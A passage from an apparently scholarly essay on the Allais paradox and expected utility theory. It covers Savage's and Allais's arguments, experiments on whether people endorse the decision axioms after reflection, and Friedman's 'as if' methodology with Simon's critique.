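2. Looking at the table, he supposes that his ticket is one of the first eleven, and finds that on this supposition he prefers Gamble 3 to Gamble 4. Supposing instead that it is one of the other 89, he is indifferent, because both gambles pay nothing. He also thinks that he may well draw one of the first eleven. These attitudes, too, come to him without any reasoning.
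3. He puts them together. Rather Gamble 3 if the ticket is among the first eleven, either one if it is not, and it may be among them, so rather Gamble 3.
4. He now prefers 3 to 4 and also 4 to 3, and the older preference disappears.

Only the third stage is reasoning. Savage uses the sure-thing principle there as a rule for deriving one attitude about gambles from others. He uses no premise about rationality, not even the premise that it requires him to satisfy the principle, so the first of Broome's obstacles does not arise. Similarly, a person can infer that the streets are wet because it is raining without believing anything about logic.

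The fourth stage of the reconstruction relies on another passage in Savage's book, about circular preferences. Savage reports that when he sets three such preferences side by side, he feels uncomfortable, much as he does when he notices a contradiction among his beliefs. Looking at them, he finds without any argument that at least one is not a preference, "at any rate not any more."

This passage doesn't fit the lunch perfectly, since Savage said he still felt drawn to Gamble 4. Dietrich and colleagues interpret him as approving of one preference and not the other, even when the other returns. That may be the most natural way to understand "error" here, but it makes the claim more modest than it sounds. On this reading, Savage had two inclinations and on reflection identified with one of them, rather than discovering a fact about Gamble 4.

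*The Noble Savage* defends a more robust reading, on which Savage's original choices were not like a slip in arithmetic. Great mathematicians make such slips, and nobody concludes that the foundations of arithmetic are unsound, so perhaps clever people who make the Allais choices have simply slipped too. But someone who adds 11,866 to 14,977 and gets 26,853 instead of 26,843 was trying to follow rules that she accepts, and failed. Savage was not trying to follow any rule when he chose over lunch. He had not misread the prizes or the chances, which according to his own theory are all that a person needs to know about a gamble, and he did not act against his better judgement. At most he failed to notice that the choice between Gambles 3 and 4 is connected with a simpler one.

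### Why the choice gave way

Savage could have restored consistency by giving up the sure-thing principle. His reasons for keeping it will not persuade anyone who doubts it. He says that tickets 12 to 100 make no difference and that he "therefore" attends to the others, but that inference relies on the principle itself. An opponent who thinks a person may reasonably care what tickets 12 to 100 pay will reject the inference.

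Savage wanted to find out, rather than prove, whether the principle would still seem right to him in a case that an able critic had designed to make it seem wrong. Dietrich and colleagues think he saw this as a duty of good faith, because he could not honestly defend a principle whose implications he rejected after careful thought. The episode was a real test, because the principle might have stopped seeming right to him, but its only subject had spent years building a theory on the principle.

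Savage's two preferences are almost equally well supported if we consider only how he came to hold them. He reasoned his way to the later one, but a conclusion is no more secure than its premises, and one of his premises was a spontaneous reaction, just like his earlier preference for Gamble 4. The difference is that he had the earlier reaction while looking at a list of chances and the later one while looking at a table of tickets. Savage trusted the table because his theory starts from states and acts, not from probabilities, so a table of this kind represents a gamble as he thought it really is. A person who thinks of a gamble as a list of prizes with their chances has no such reason to trust the table more.

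The principle rules out choosing both Gamble 1 and Gamble 4, but it doesn't determine which choice to change. Savage kept Gamble 1 because he preferred the gift to ten chances in eleven of the larger sum. A reader who accepts the principle but has the opposite preference would have to keep Gamble 4 and switch from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2.

Savage's question about the gift favours Gamble 3, though. When he set aside tickets 12 to 100, Gamble 3 turned from an 11 per cent chance into a certainty, so anybody who likes certainty will prefer it, for the same reason that she preferred Gamble 1. Allais could reply that the attraction of certainty was legitimate in the first situation, where $500,000 was guaranteed, but that Savage had brought it into the second, where the money was not guaranteed.

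The Norwegian economist Ole Hagen raised a different objection in 1972, and Allais later took it up. If the ten winning tickets of Gamble 4 are moved from numbers 2–11 to numbers 91–100, the chances stay the same, but Gambles 3 and 4 now agree only on tickets 12 to 90. On the remaining 21 tickets, a person must choose between eleven that pay $500,000 and ten others that pay $2,500,000, and this choice no longer resembles the first situation. Mongin concludes that Savage's reasoning was specious and that he had picked a convenient special case.

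This seems too severe. Allais himself held that a rational man goes by the objective probabilities when he has them. Such a man should regard the two versions of Gamble 4 as equally good, so whatever he rightly concludes about one is true of the other. If the sure-thing principle is correct, Savage needs only one table. Hagen's table is more useful to someone who is undecided about the principle. She can start from it, notice that she still prefers Gamble 4, and apply that preference to Savage's table, where it counts against the principle.

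### Allais's rational man

Mongin shows that Allais meant his choice problems as an objection to expected utility theory as a norm, though economists now usually treat the Allais choices as evidence that the theory is false as a description. In the 1953 French article that made them famous, Allais wrote about the "rational man", whom he distinguished from the "real man", and argued his case in four steps.

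He first set the descriptive claim aside. He said that the theory does not fit the behaviour of real people and that his opponents agreed, which slightly exaggerated what they had said at the conference. The remaining question was whether a rational man should follow the theory. He then argued that deriving the theory from axioms cannot settle this, because we can still ask whether a rational man should satisfy the axioms.

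In the third step Allais proposed an abstract definition of rationality under risk. It requires that the agent's preferences form an ordering, that he use objective probabilities if they are available, and that he not choose a lottery that another one stochastically dominates. Allais argued correctly that the expected utility formula does not follow from these conditions.

Suppose a woman values a lottery by dividing its prize money into steps, multiplying each step by the cube of her chance of winning at least that much, and adding the results. She values a sure $500,000 at $500,000. In Gamble 2 she has a 99 per cent chance of the first $500,000, which she values at about $485,150, and a 10 per cent chance of the next $2,000,000, which she values at $2,000. The total is less than $500,000, so she takes Gamble 1. By the same rule, Gamble 3 is worth about $666 to her and Gamble 4 is worth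 $2,500, so she takes Gamble 4. Her preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, she uses the stated probabilities, and she never chooses a dominated lottery. She is extremely cautious, but the only axiom she violates is independence. Economists have since developed a family of theories of this kind, called rank-dependent utility.

Defenders of expected utility theory could answer that Allais's definition left out part of what rationality is. This is presumably why he added a fourth step, an "experimental definition" of rationality. We can observe the behaviour of people whom everybody considers rational instead of laying down conditions. Allais claimed that such people, if they are very prudent and know the probability calculus, make the Allais choices.

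Allais gave two reasons why they might. One is the value of certainty. Gamble 1 guarantees a fortune and Gamble 2 does not, and a very prudent person may value the guarantee more than a good chance of a larger fortune. In the second situation neither gamble guarantees anything, so the same person may be bolder and go by the average payoff. Allais made clear that he did not mean risk aversion in the technical sense, which a flattening utility curve can already represent.

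Allais's other reason is that chances can complement one another. Gamble 1 combines an 11% chance of winning $500,000 with an 89% chance of winning the same sum, so the prize is guaranteed. Gamble 3 combines the same 11% chance with an 89% chance of winning nothing. Allais thought that a person need not value the 11% chance equally in both gambles.

Allais gave Samuelson the same answer. Only one outcome of a lottery can occur, but before the draw a person has all the chances at once. Samuelson's woman asks what she will care about after the coin has landed tails. Allais objected that she is choosing before the toss, and that reasoning from afterwards leaves out how the chances combine, which is an essential part of what she is choosing. Samuelson's premise that she can have only one outcome is true, but it does not show that she must value each chance separately. That also requires assuming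 that a lottery is worth exactly what its parts are worth taken one at a time, which is very close to the axiom Samuelson wanted to justify.

A more gruesome example, which the engineer Georges Morlat put forward at the conference, shows that the point does not depend on certainty.

| | Guillotine | 1,000 francs | 2,000 francs | 1,000,000 francs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, option A | 1% | 49% | 50% | 0 |
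| First choice, option B | 2% | 48% | 0 | 50% |
| Second choice, option A | 49% | 1% | 50% | 0 |
| Second choice, option B | 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% |

Morlat said that many reasonable people take A in the first choice and B in the second, because the two risks of death seem very similar when both are about a half. No option in his example is safe. The second choice differs from the first only in that a 48 per cent chance of 1,000 francs, which A and B share, has become a 48 per cent chance of death, so choosing A and then B violates independence. A defender of the axiom can reply that an extra 1 per cent chance of being beheaded is as bad in the second choice as in the first, since it means one more death in a hundred either way. Many people will find that reply stronger here than in Allais's example, because a life is harder to dismiss as trivial than a 1 per cent chance of a prize.

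Mongin distinguishes two conclusions that Allais drew without clearly separating them. The weak one is that a person can depart from expected utility theory and still be rational. The strong one is that rationality sometimes requires departing from it. Allais was certainly tempted by the strong one, since he wrote that some implications of independence can be "entirely irrational in some psychological situations", but his two reasons do not establish it. Economists regard a utility curve that flattens as neither rational nor irrational, because consistency neither requires nor forbids it. A taste for guarantees seems to have the same status. It may permit a prudent person to make the Allais choices, but it does not oblige anyone to make them.

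Mongin suggests that, to reach the strong conclusion, Allais needed to consider the rationality of the person as well as that of the choices. In several passages Allais seems to think of the rational man as someone who tries to bring his choices under general rules that he is prepared to defend, and who does not change his mind when an opponent challenges him. A man whose rule is never to gamble with a guaranteed fortune, and otherwise to take the higher average, must choose Gambles 1 and 4, and it would be irrational of him to choose 3. But if another man's rule is to ignore tickets that pay the same under either option, then by the same standard he must not choose both 1 and 4.

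Allais cited himself as someone who had heard the objections and kept to his choices. He identified other rational people by general consent, and mostly questioned decision theorists and his own students at an elite engineering school, a selection that critics have mocked. Savage would have counted as rational by general consent. At lunch he answered as Allais had predicted, and if the test had stopped there, he would have been an excellent example of a rational man who chose as Allais did. After thinking about it for longer, with Allais's objections in front of him, he settled on Gambles 1 and 3 and was prepared to defend the rule that led him there. The weak conclusion is consistent with both men's choices. The strong one requires a reason why a prudent man who reflects as Savage did should have kept his first answer, and Allais did not supply one.

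## Whether people accept the axioms when they reflect

Savage and Allais both thought hard about the same four gambles and reached opposite conclusions. Each had a theory at stake, so their disagreement is poor evidence about anybody else. Other people's choices do not help much by themselves, because someone who chooses Gambles 1 and 4 in a laboratory may not have noticed that the two choices are connected. To find out whether they would defend those choices, an experimenter has to explain the connection and see what they do.

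The economist Itzhak Gilboa turned this idea into a definition in 2010. A person's behaviour is rational for her exactly when she does not wish to change it after somebody confronts her with an analysis of it. Dietrich and colleagues explain that Gilboa wanted theorists who face evidence against the axioms "to go out and preach our classical theories" instead of revising them. If the listeners then want to change their choices, the theory has succeeded as a norm. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made a similar assumption in the 1979 paper that introduced prospect theory, a rival to expected utility theory as a description of behaviour. They wrote that people normally correct inconsistent preferences when they notice them, but often get no chance to notice.

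On Gilboa's definition, the same pair of choices can be irrational for Savage and rational for Allais. Someone who keeps her choices because she can't be bothered to think again also counts as rational, an awkward consequence that, according to Mongin, Gilboa recognised.

### Four early experiments

Researchers had tried preaching the axioms to people long before Gilboa recommended it. MacCrimmon (1968) gave 38 business people problems in the form of financial decisions, each designed to test one of five axioms. In his version of Allais's problem, they first chose and then read two answers, which he said came from other subjects. One answer justified choosing the equivalents of Gambles 2 and 4 with a paraphrase of the independence axiom. The other justified the Allais choices by the value of certainty. The subjects wrote down which answer they preferred and why, repeated the process twice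 with small changes, and finally discussed it with MacCrimmon in person. During these interviews they moved towards the axiom.

An interviewer checking that people have understood an argument can easily end up persuading them of it. MacCrimmon also assigned the prizes to particular states of the world, as Savage did with his tickets, so he was testing something closer to the sure-thing principle than to independence. He reported a general shift but did not count how many people ended with choices that matched the reasons they had endorsed, and Mongin thinks he needed that figure.

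Paul Slovic and Tversky (1974) replaced the interview with a second round of choices and again stated only the probabilities. Subjects whose choices had fit the theory read an argument in the style of Allais, and the others read one in the style of Savage. Afterwards, 17 of the 29 made the Allais choices. No money was at stake, and the Allais choosers would have been a minority if three of them had chosen differently. In a second experiment, 39 other people read the same arguments and rated them on a numerical scale before choosing. Their ratings tended to favour Allais's argument, but their choices clearly followed Savage's. Slovic and Tversky could not reconcile the two results and drew no general conclusion.

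Moskowitz (1974) let his subjects discuss the arguments with each other between the two rounds. Their choices moved towards expected utility theory, but a significant proportion still made the Allais choices. Having subjects discuss the arguments removes the experimenter's influence, though a confident subject may influence the others just as much.

In all three studies people judged arguments about particular gambles. MacCrimmon and Larsson (1979) instead asked 19 subjects to make many choices and then rate a long list of general rules from 0 to 10. Some rules were axioms, and others, such as preferring certainty in some circumstances, contradicted them. On average, the certainty rule scored higher than the axioms. But most ratings were above 5, so the subjects may have been inclined to approve of whatever they read.

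Participants' marks for the rules matched their choices only some of the time. One set of problems used the common ratio effect, in which many people reverse their preference between two gambles when the experimenter divides both chances of winning by the same number. Here 12 of the 19 participants chose clearly against the axioms, and as a group they gave the certainty rule notably higher marks. In the problems modelled on Allais's, however, the 10 people who always chose as the theory requires gave its rules lower average marks than the certainty rule. MacCrimmon and Larsson concluded that "many careful, intelligent decision makers do seem to violate some axioms" even after reflection. Mongin regrets that they published averages, because only individual results could show who had rejected an axiom for a reason and who was merely erratic.

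### Endorsing a rule and then breaking it

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, paid people to reveal which axioms they wanted to follow. Their 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, first saw a series of rules in which coloured circles stood for unknown lotteries that could pay up to $30. For each rule, they decided whether to have it determine their choice or to choose for themselves. If the dice later picked that decision for payment, the rule was applied to those who had accepted it. The rules included six axioms and six "control axioms", each of which reversed one of the six. Under the reverse of transitivity, for example, someone who prefers A to B and B to C gets C rather than A.

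On average, about 85 per cent of the subjects accepted each axiom and about 10 per cent accepted each control. The subjects then made 33 choices that the experimenters had picked to provoke violations. Those who had accepted an axiom violated it 30 per cent of the time, and those who had not violated it 24 per cent of the time. The difference could be due to chance, so accepting an axiom apparently did not help people follow it.

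In the last stage, subjects saw each rule they had accepted next to the choices that broke it. They could change the choices, give up the rule, do both, or do neither. The experimenters told them there were no right answers. An online version with 500 people tested only independence and its opposite.

| Rule | Violations | Changed choices to fit the rule | Gave up the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
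| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Consistency (choose the same way between the same two lotteries) | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives (a lottery chosen from three is also chosen from two of them) | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence (replacing a component that two lotteries share leaves their ranking unchanged) | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
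| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Stochastic dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six control axioms | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

(In the remaining cases, subjects changed both the rule and the choices, or changed their choices without removing the conflict.)

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by the subjects' own standards, as Savage thought his own violation was. The totals support this conclusion, since people usually kept the axiom when they resolved a conflict with one, but usually dropped the control when they resolved a conflict with a control.

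The evidence for independence itself is much weaker. In the laboratory, subjects left nearly half of their violations unresolved and changed their choices in only a third. Online subjects were as ready to change their choices to fit the opposite of independence as to fit independence. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that online subjects may pay less attention, but inattention may then also explain some of the changes in favour of independence. The online subjects also took a test of cognitive reflection, whose questions have tempting wrong answers. Among those who scored below average, 36 per cent changed their choices to fit independence and 17 per cent gave it up. Among those who scored above average, 27 per cent changed their choices and 30 per cent gave it up. If careful thought led people to accept the axiom, we would expect the higher scorers to accept it more often, though this is only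 a correlation and the test is a crude measure of careful thought.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data axiom by axiom. They reproduced the original figures exactly, but found that people were reliably more willing to correct violations of an axiom than violations of its opposite for only two axioms, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. They then ran a new online experiment on the second of these with 451 people and confirmed all the main results, with smaller effects. They attribute the weaker results for the other axioms to their being harder to grasp, so that people may not recognise a violation even when someone points it out.

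That may be true, but for some axioms the comparison is too small to be informative. Subjects violated consistency 52 times and corrected 79 per cent of those violations, but they violated its opposite only seven times. Failing to find a difference there is weak evidence that people are content to violate consistency. The negative result for independence is harder to dismiss because the online sample is large. Bayle and colleagues also found that 55 of the 86 papers they examined cite the 2022 study as evidence or motivation for treating violations as mistakes, a general claim that does not distinguish between the axioms.

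### Arguments against people's own choices

Bayle and colleagues contrast these results with those of Humphrey and Kruse (2024), who repeated Slovic and Tversky's first experiment with 147 people and real payments. The subjects in the repeat saw gambles as rows of 100 numbered tickets, the last 75 of which paid the same in either gamble. At first 60 subjects violated the sure-thing principle, about as many in one direction as in the other. These 60 read Savage's argument, the other 87 read Allais's, and everybody chose again.

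After the preaching, 61 people violated the principle, compared with 60 before. Of the original 60, 32 had switched to choices that the principle allows, while 33 others had switched the other way. The violations had also become far more uniform, with 50 people making the Allais choices and only 11 making the reverse pair, which nobody has found an argument for. Humphrey and Kruse conclude that Allais was right that a person can reasonably violate the principle.

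Their figures also give Savage some support. Just over half of the people who read his argument switched to the choices he recommended, against 36 per cent for Allais's argument. More people switched to the Allais choices than away from them, partly because more people had not made those choices to begin with. The experiment's best-supported finding is that both arguments persuade many people who had chosen otherwise, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that one of them is a plain mistake that an explanation will clear up.

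Other researchers have asked people to reconsider their choices without arguing for the axioms. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2021), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, put hypothetical questions about investing for retirement to 596 students at Cornell University. They described the same choice in different ways, pointed out where a student's answers disagreed, and let the student reconsider. On average the new answers were more consistent with almost all of the axioms they tested, with one exception that involved a counterfactual reference point. The students never had to judge an axiom stated in general terms. Breig and Feldman did less to prompt changes, only showing people their earlier choices among risky payoffs and letting them revise. Studies of this kind generally find that revised choices fit expected utility theory better than the original ones. But when nobody has told a person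 what was wrong with her first choice, it is hard to know whether her second is better informed.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck had made the axioms look too good by listing them beside nonsensical rules, and by not showing people why they might want to break them. They dropped the control axioms, called the rest "choice assistants", and tested stochastic dominance, transitivity, consistency and branch independence. They chose gambles in which a person might break an axiom in order to avoid regret, such as these two:

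| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second gamble | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles give a 20 per cent chance of €30. The first also gives a 42 per cent chance of €9, compared with 38 per cent for the second, so the first stochastically dominates. But a person who takes the first has a one-in-five chance of winning nothing and knowing that the second would have paid €30. If she takes the second, the most she can miss out on is €21. In an earlier experiment with the same gambles for smaller stakes in pounds, 42 per cent of 90 subjects took the second.

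At the start, between 40 and just over 80 per cent of the subjects accepted each axiom, depending on the axiom. At the end, subjects could revise all their decisions, including choices that had broken no rule. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the subject finally corrected it and endorsed the axiom, and intentional if she kept it and did not endorse the axiom. Nearly 70 per cent of the violations that fitted either definition were intentional. They could classify only about half of the subjects. Of these, 24 per cent never violated an axiom, 24 per cent made only mistakes, and 52 per cent, or roughly a quarter of all subjects, intentionally violated at least one axiom.

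### Why the results differ

Pressure from the experimenter explains some of the disagreement, though probably not most of it. The problem is worst in MacCrimmon's interviews. Nielsen and Rehbeck tried to avoid it by confronting people with a rule those people had chosen themselves. They also point out that few of Slovic and Tversky's subjects gave way to an argument from an authority, which suggests that people in these experiments are not especially obedient. But someone who sees that she broke a rule she has just accepted may change her choices to avoid looking muddled.

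The order of the stages seems to matter more. Slovic and Tversky used the same problems and arguments in both their experiments. People who chose first mostly ended with the Allais choices, and people who read and marked the arguments first mostly did not. Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects accepted independence as a pattern of coloured circles, before they had seen a gamble that might make them regret accepting it. Allais's objection was about choices where one option is a guaranteed fortune, which the coloured circles don't show. The abstract question is a fair test of independence as a general principle, but it leaves out the main reason for doubting it.

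The experiments also differ in what people could revise. Humphrey and Kruse's subjects could change only their choices, and could not report that they found an argument convincing but still wanted the other gamble. Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects could give up the axiom instead, but only those who had first accepted an axiom got the chance to revise. The 17 per cent who rejected independence at the outset, perhaps the people most likely to defend their violations, therefore had no chance to do so.

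Inertia is the most troublesome factor because each design scores it differently. Nielsen and Rehbeck record an unresolved conflict when a subject accepts an axiom, breaks it and then does nothing. If a subject declines an axiom, breaks it and then does nothing, Herweg and colleagues count her as an intentional violator, even if she has stopped reading the screen. There is some evidence of fatigue. In one version of Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, people had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, so they accepted more rules and had more conflicts to deal with. They left 33 per cent of the first conflicts alone and 65 per cent of the last. But people left almost as many conflicts unresolved online, where they had to state whether they wanted to keep their choices, as in the laboratory, where doing nothing took no effort. Gilboa and two co-authors argued in 2009 that a person can sensibly hold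 on to a general rule and to a particular choice that conflicts with it, without abandoning either for good, and some of these subjects may have been doing that.

### Evidence against a norm

Guala's normative falsification depends on someone's judgement of which choices seem rational. If only theorists judge, each side can dismiss the other's examples. Experiments that ask people to reflect on their choices collect judgements from a wider group, and can show whether a choice still seems reasonable to people who have heard the case against it.

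Allais picked his rational people in advance, by reputation, but Mongin proposes using a three-stage experiment to identify them. People choose among gambles, then score general rules and perhaps discuss them, and then choose again among different gambles. Only those whose final choices agree with the rules they endorsed count as rational, whether or not they changed their first choices. The last round uses new gambles so that people cannot follow their rules merely by repeating old answers. If the people who pass this test make the Allais choices, that is better evidence against the axioms than a count of everyone's choices. Vincent Eli ran an experiment along these lines for a 2017 doctoral thesis and found that, among the subjects who passed, supporters of a certainty rule outnumbered supporters of expected utility. Mongin adds that someone should check this with a wider set of rules.

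Nielsen and Rehbeck's data show a weakness in Mongin's test. Some of their subjects accepted the opposite of independence, broke it, and then changed their choices to obey it. By Mongin's criterion these people are rational, since their final choices agree with a rule they endorse. He does suggest testing whether a person's rules agree with one another, which would exclude anyone who had also accepted independence, but not someone who had accepted only its opposite. To exclude that person, we need to say that the rule is a bad one, which is a judgement about rationality that we wanted the experiment to provide.

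A more general objection is that the number of people who endorse an axiom doesn't show whether it is a requirement of rationality. If most people still believed, after a patient explanation, that a fair coin is due to land tails after five heads, no one would revise probability theory, and the objector sees no reason to treat independence differently. A defender of the experiments can answer that we have a proof about the coin and can check it by tossing one, while the case for independence rests on its appeal to people who consider it. Marschak and Savage both relied on that appeal. If independence does not appeal to careful people who have understood it, its defenders cannot go on citing the appeal as though everyone felt it.

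So the results from Slovic and Tversky, Humphrey and Kruse, and Nielsen and Rehbeck's table are good evidence against the claim that every reasonable person accepts independence once she understands it, but they are not evidence that the people who reject it are right. To judge that, we need to know their reasons, which may not support the conclusion their choices suggest. The person who takes the dominated gamble to avoid regret violates stochastic dominance only if her outcomes are just sums of money. If regret is one of her outcomes, as the cancer patient's dread might be, her choice may fit expected utility theory.

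## Friedman's "as if" reading

The experiments on reflection bear on whether people should satisfy the axioms, but an economist who only wants to forecast how many households will insure their homes need not ask what they think of the independence axiom. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage used the theory in this way in *The Utility Analysis of Choices Involving Risk* (1948), six years before Savage presented the axioms as a way to police his own decisions. *Economics versus psychology* (Schilirò, 2017) makes the 1948 paper central to its account of how economists came to separate their theory of choice from psychology.

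### Insurance and lottery tickets

People pay insurers to take on their risks, and many of the same people buy lottery tickets, which add a risk. Both purchases lose money on average. A utility curve that keeps flattening as wealth rises, like Bernoulli's, explains the insurance but not the tickets. Alfred Marshall, the leading British economist of the late nineteenth century, responded by denying that people maximise utility when they choose among risks. Friedman and Savage instead kept that assumption and let the curve flatten in some places and steepen in others.

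Suppose a woman has an income of $30,000 and the utility function u(x) = x³ + 100x, where x is her final income minus $30,000, in thousands of dollars. Her utility curve gets flatter as her income rises to $30,000 and steeper above that. She faces a 1 per cent chance of a fire that would cost her $20,000, and an insurer offers to cover it for $400, twice the average loss. A lottery offers her a 1 per cent chance of winning $20,000, also for $400, twice the average prize.

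If she buys neither, a fire takes her to x = −20, where her utility is −8,000 − 2,000 = −10,000, and otherwise she stays at 0. Her expected utility is therefore −100. If she buys only the insurance, she is at x = −0.4 for certain, with a utility of about −40.1. The same arithmetic for the other options, assuming that the fire and the draw are independent, gives these results:

| | Average change in income | Expected utility |
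|---|---|---|
| Neither | −$200 | −100.0 |
| Insurance only | −$400 | −40.1 |
| Ticket only | −$400 | −49.6 |
| Both | −$600 | 10.3 |

She buys both contracts, although this loses more money on average than any other option. If she valued each dollar of $20,000 as she values each of a few hundred dollars, the sum would be worth 2,000 units of utility to her. But losing $20,000 lowers her utility by 10,000 units and winning it raises her utility by 10,000, so she is willing to pay double the fair price for either contract.

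This curve has a defect that Friedman and Savage avoided. Because it keeps getting steeper, the woman would always prefer a bigger prize with a smaller chance. Half the chance of $40,000 is worth 340 units to her, against 100 for the original prize, and halving the chance again for a prize of $80,000 is worth more still. But lotteries usually divide the money among several prizes, which was one of five facts about insurance and gambling that Friedman and Savage set out to explain. They therefore made their curve flatten again at high incomes. It is steep in the middle, where a gain would lift a household into a higher social class, and flatter on either side.

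### What "as if" claims

Friedman and Savage expected most readers to object that nobody consults a wiggly utility curve before buying a lottery ticket. People often do not know the odds, and few could work out an expected utility if they did. In a passage that Starmer quotes at length, they replied that the objection was natural but irrelevant. They claimed only that, in a particular class of decisions, people behave as if they knew the odds and as if they calculated and compared expected utilities.

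The claim is that there is a utility function u such that, in nearly all decisions of the relevant class, people choose the option with the highest Σ pᵢu(xᵢ). It does not imply that anyone calculates the sum, consciously or otherwise, or that u measures something in anyone's head. Neither what people say about how they decide nor what psychologists may discover about their thinking counts for or against it. Friedman and Savage wrote that "the test by results is the only possible method" of judging whether such a statement is a good enough approximation for the purpose at hand.

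Their illustration was an expert billiard player. We could predict his shots very well by supposing that he estimates the angles by eye, knows the equations for the best directions of travel, solves them instantly, and makes the balls go where the solution requires. We don't believe he does any of this, but we trust the predictions because a player who could not somehow reach much the same results would not be an expert.

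Friedman turned this into a general method in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), which Hausman's *The Philosophy of Economics* (2007) reprints with replies by Herbert Simon and Hausman himself. Friedman argued that economists should judge a theory by how well it predicts the phenomena it is meant to explain, compared with its rivals, and that the realism of its assumptions is not a separate test. He thought important theories tend to have assumptions that are "wildly inaccurate descriptive representations of reality", because a theory that explains much by little has to leave most things out, though he added that unrealistic assumptions do not make a theory important. One of his examples is the hypothesis that the leaves on a tree arrange themselves as if each sought the most sunlight, knew the laws of optics, and could move at once to any free position. It correctly implies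 that leaves are usually denser on the south side, and Friedman saw no reason to reject it because leaves have not learned optics. Asked how he decides where to hit the ball, the billiard player may say that he "just figures it out" and then rub a rabbit's foot. Friedman thought a businessman's account of how he sets prices was about as informative.

The "as if" argument suits the billiard player better than the buyer of insurance for two reasons. First, we call him an expert because his shots go in. Friedman had a similar argument for firms, since those that stray far from maximum profit tend to go out of business, but buying the wrong insurance policy does not usually eliminate a household. Second, we can work out the best shot from the positions of the balls without watching him play, but we cannot work out the best insurance policy for the woman in the example without her utility function,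 and the only evidence for that function is what she buys.

### What the reading permits and rules out

An economist who accepts the "as if" reading does not need realistic assumptions about the mind, and need not even believe that people have utilities. She can use expected utility theory for insurance and some other theory for courtship, and drop either if another theory predicts better.

On Friedman's reading, an economist has no reason to expect the theory to work outside the kinds of decisions on which somebody has tested it. Friedman's example is the formula for a fall in a vacuum, which gives nearly the right time for a compact ball dropped from a roof. It is badly wrong for a feather, and it also fails for a ball dropped from 30,000 feet, even though the air is thinner up there. Friedman concluded that a statement of where the formula works is part of the hypothesis, and the part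 most likely to change with experience. A utility curve that fits purchases of fire insurance therefore may not fit choices among pensions or surgical operations.

On this reading, if the theory is about household insurance and lottery tickets, the Allais choices do not refute it, because a hypothetical choice between gifts of $500,000 and $2,500,000 lies outside its domain. But if an economist claims that the theory covers all choices under risk, it predicts the Allais choices wrongly, and she cannot defend it by saying that the people who made them were confused.

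The "as if" reading gives no ground for calling a violation a mistake. A feather that drifts to the ground has not made an error. A billiard player who misses has made one, but only because he was trying to pot the ball, and we know that without any equations. The "as if" claim does not tell us what someone buying insurance is trying to do. According to Jallais, Pradier and Teira in *Facts, Norms and Expected Utility Functions*, a choice that does not fit the theory is an exception to a model for Friedman but a breach of a rule for his co-author Savage. Savage could treat the theory as both a rule and a model because he kept the two uses separate. In his 1954 book he allowed that it might also serve as "a crude and shallow empirical theory" in suitably limited domains.

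The restriction applies to the theory's defenders as well as its critics. Starmer observes that someone who defends the theory's predictions with a model of how people reason has given up the "as if" method. Friedman and Savage argued in a 1952 sequel that the appeal of the axioms was indirect evidence for the theory as a description of behaviour, but that argument needs a premise about how people's principles affect what they do.

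### False assumptions

Simon, a social scientist, attacked Friedman's method in a short comment for a 1962 symposium. He divided the theory of the firm into three propositions: businessmen want to maximise profits (X), they can and do make the calculations this requires (Y), and prices and quantities are therefore at the levels that maximise profits (Z). As Simon understood him, Friedman held that X and Y may be false so long as Z is true.

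Simon replied that nobody has observed that firms' prices and quantities maximise profit. To check this, an economist would have to know which prices maximise profit, and she is no better able to discover that than the firm is. Any reason to believe the claim must therefore come from true propositions about businessmen, and most of the evidence suggests that businessmen do not work out which choice would maximise profit. Simon recommended finding out how they do decide and building a new theory of markets on that.

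A supporter of Friedman can answer that we can test Z without observing it directly, by checking one of its consequences, such as that a tax on a product will raise its price. Simon's objection is also weaker against Friedman and Savage's paper than against the theory of the firm, because anyone can see who buys insurance. But Simon endorsed another point, which he credited to the philosopher Ernest Nagel and to Samuelson, that does apply to the paper. The truth of Z does not support X and Y, or any consequence of X and Y that does not also follow from Z. If a utility curve with concave and convex parts correctly predicts who buys fire insurance and lottery tickets, that is not evidence that buyers know the odds, so it does not support predictions that depend on their knowing them.

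Simon also had a rival explanation of why physicists can assume a vacuum. If real conditions are close enough to the ideal case, the conclusions will be approximately right. On this view, Galileo studied falls in a vacuum because actual falls are sometimes very like them. Unrealistic assumptions are a "necessary evil", which we tolerate because scientists can only calculate so much. This suggests that expected utility theory should do best where people know the odds and the sums are easy, and worst where they have to guess at both.

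Friedman would have said that we can tell what is close enough only by seeing whether the theory works. Air pressure at sea level is near enough to zero for the ball and not for the feather, and we cannot learn this from reading a barometer. That is true if no one has dropped a feather before. But physicists later developed a theory of air resistance, and with it they can work out in advance which objects will fall nearly as they would in a vacuum. Friedman acknowledged this more general theory and noted that it came largely from attempts to explain the errors of the simple one, and therefore from studying how the simple theory's assumptions were false.

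Hausman thinks many economists find Friedman persuasive because of an argument Friedman never quite states. A good theory predicts correctly within its intended domain, so the only test of a theory is whether it does that, and nothing else about it matters. Hausman compares this with buying a used car. A good used car is safe, economical and comfortable to drive, but it does not follow that a test drive is the only useful check. If we could observe everything the car would ever do, there would be no point in looking under the bonnet. But a test drive gives only a small sample, so a mechanic's opinion of the engine is worth having, especially when we mean to use the car in new conditions or when it has broken down.

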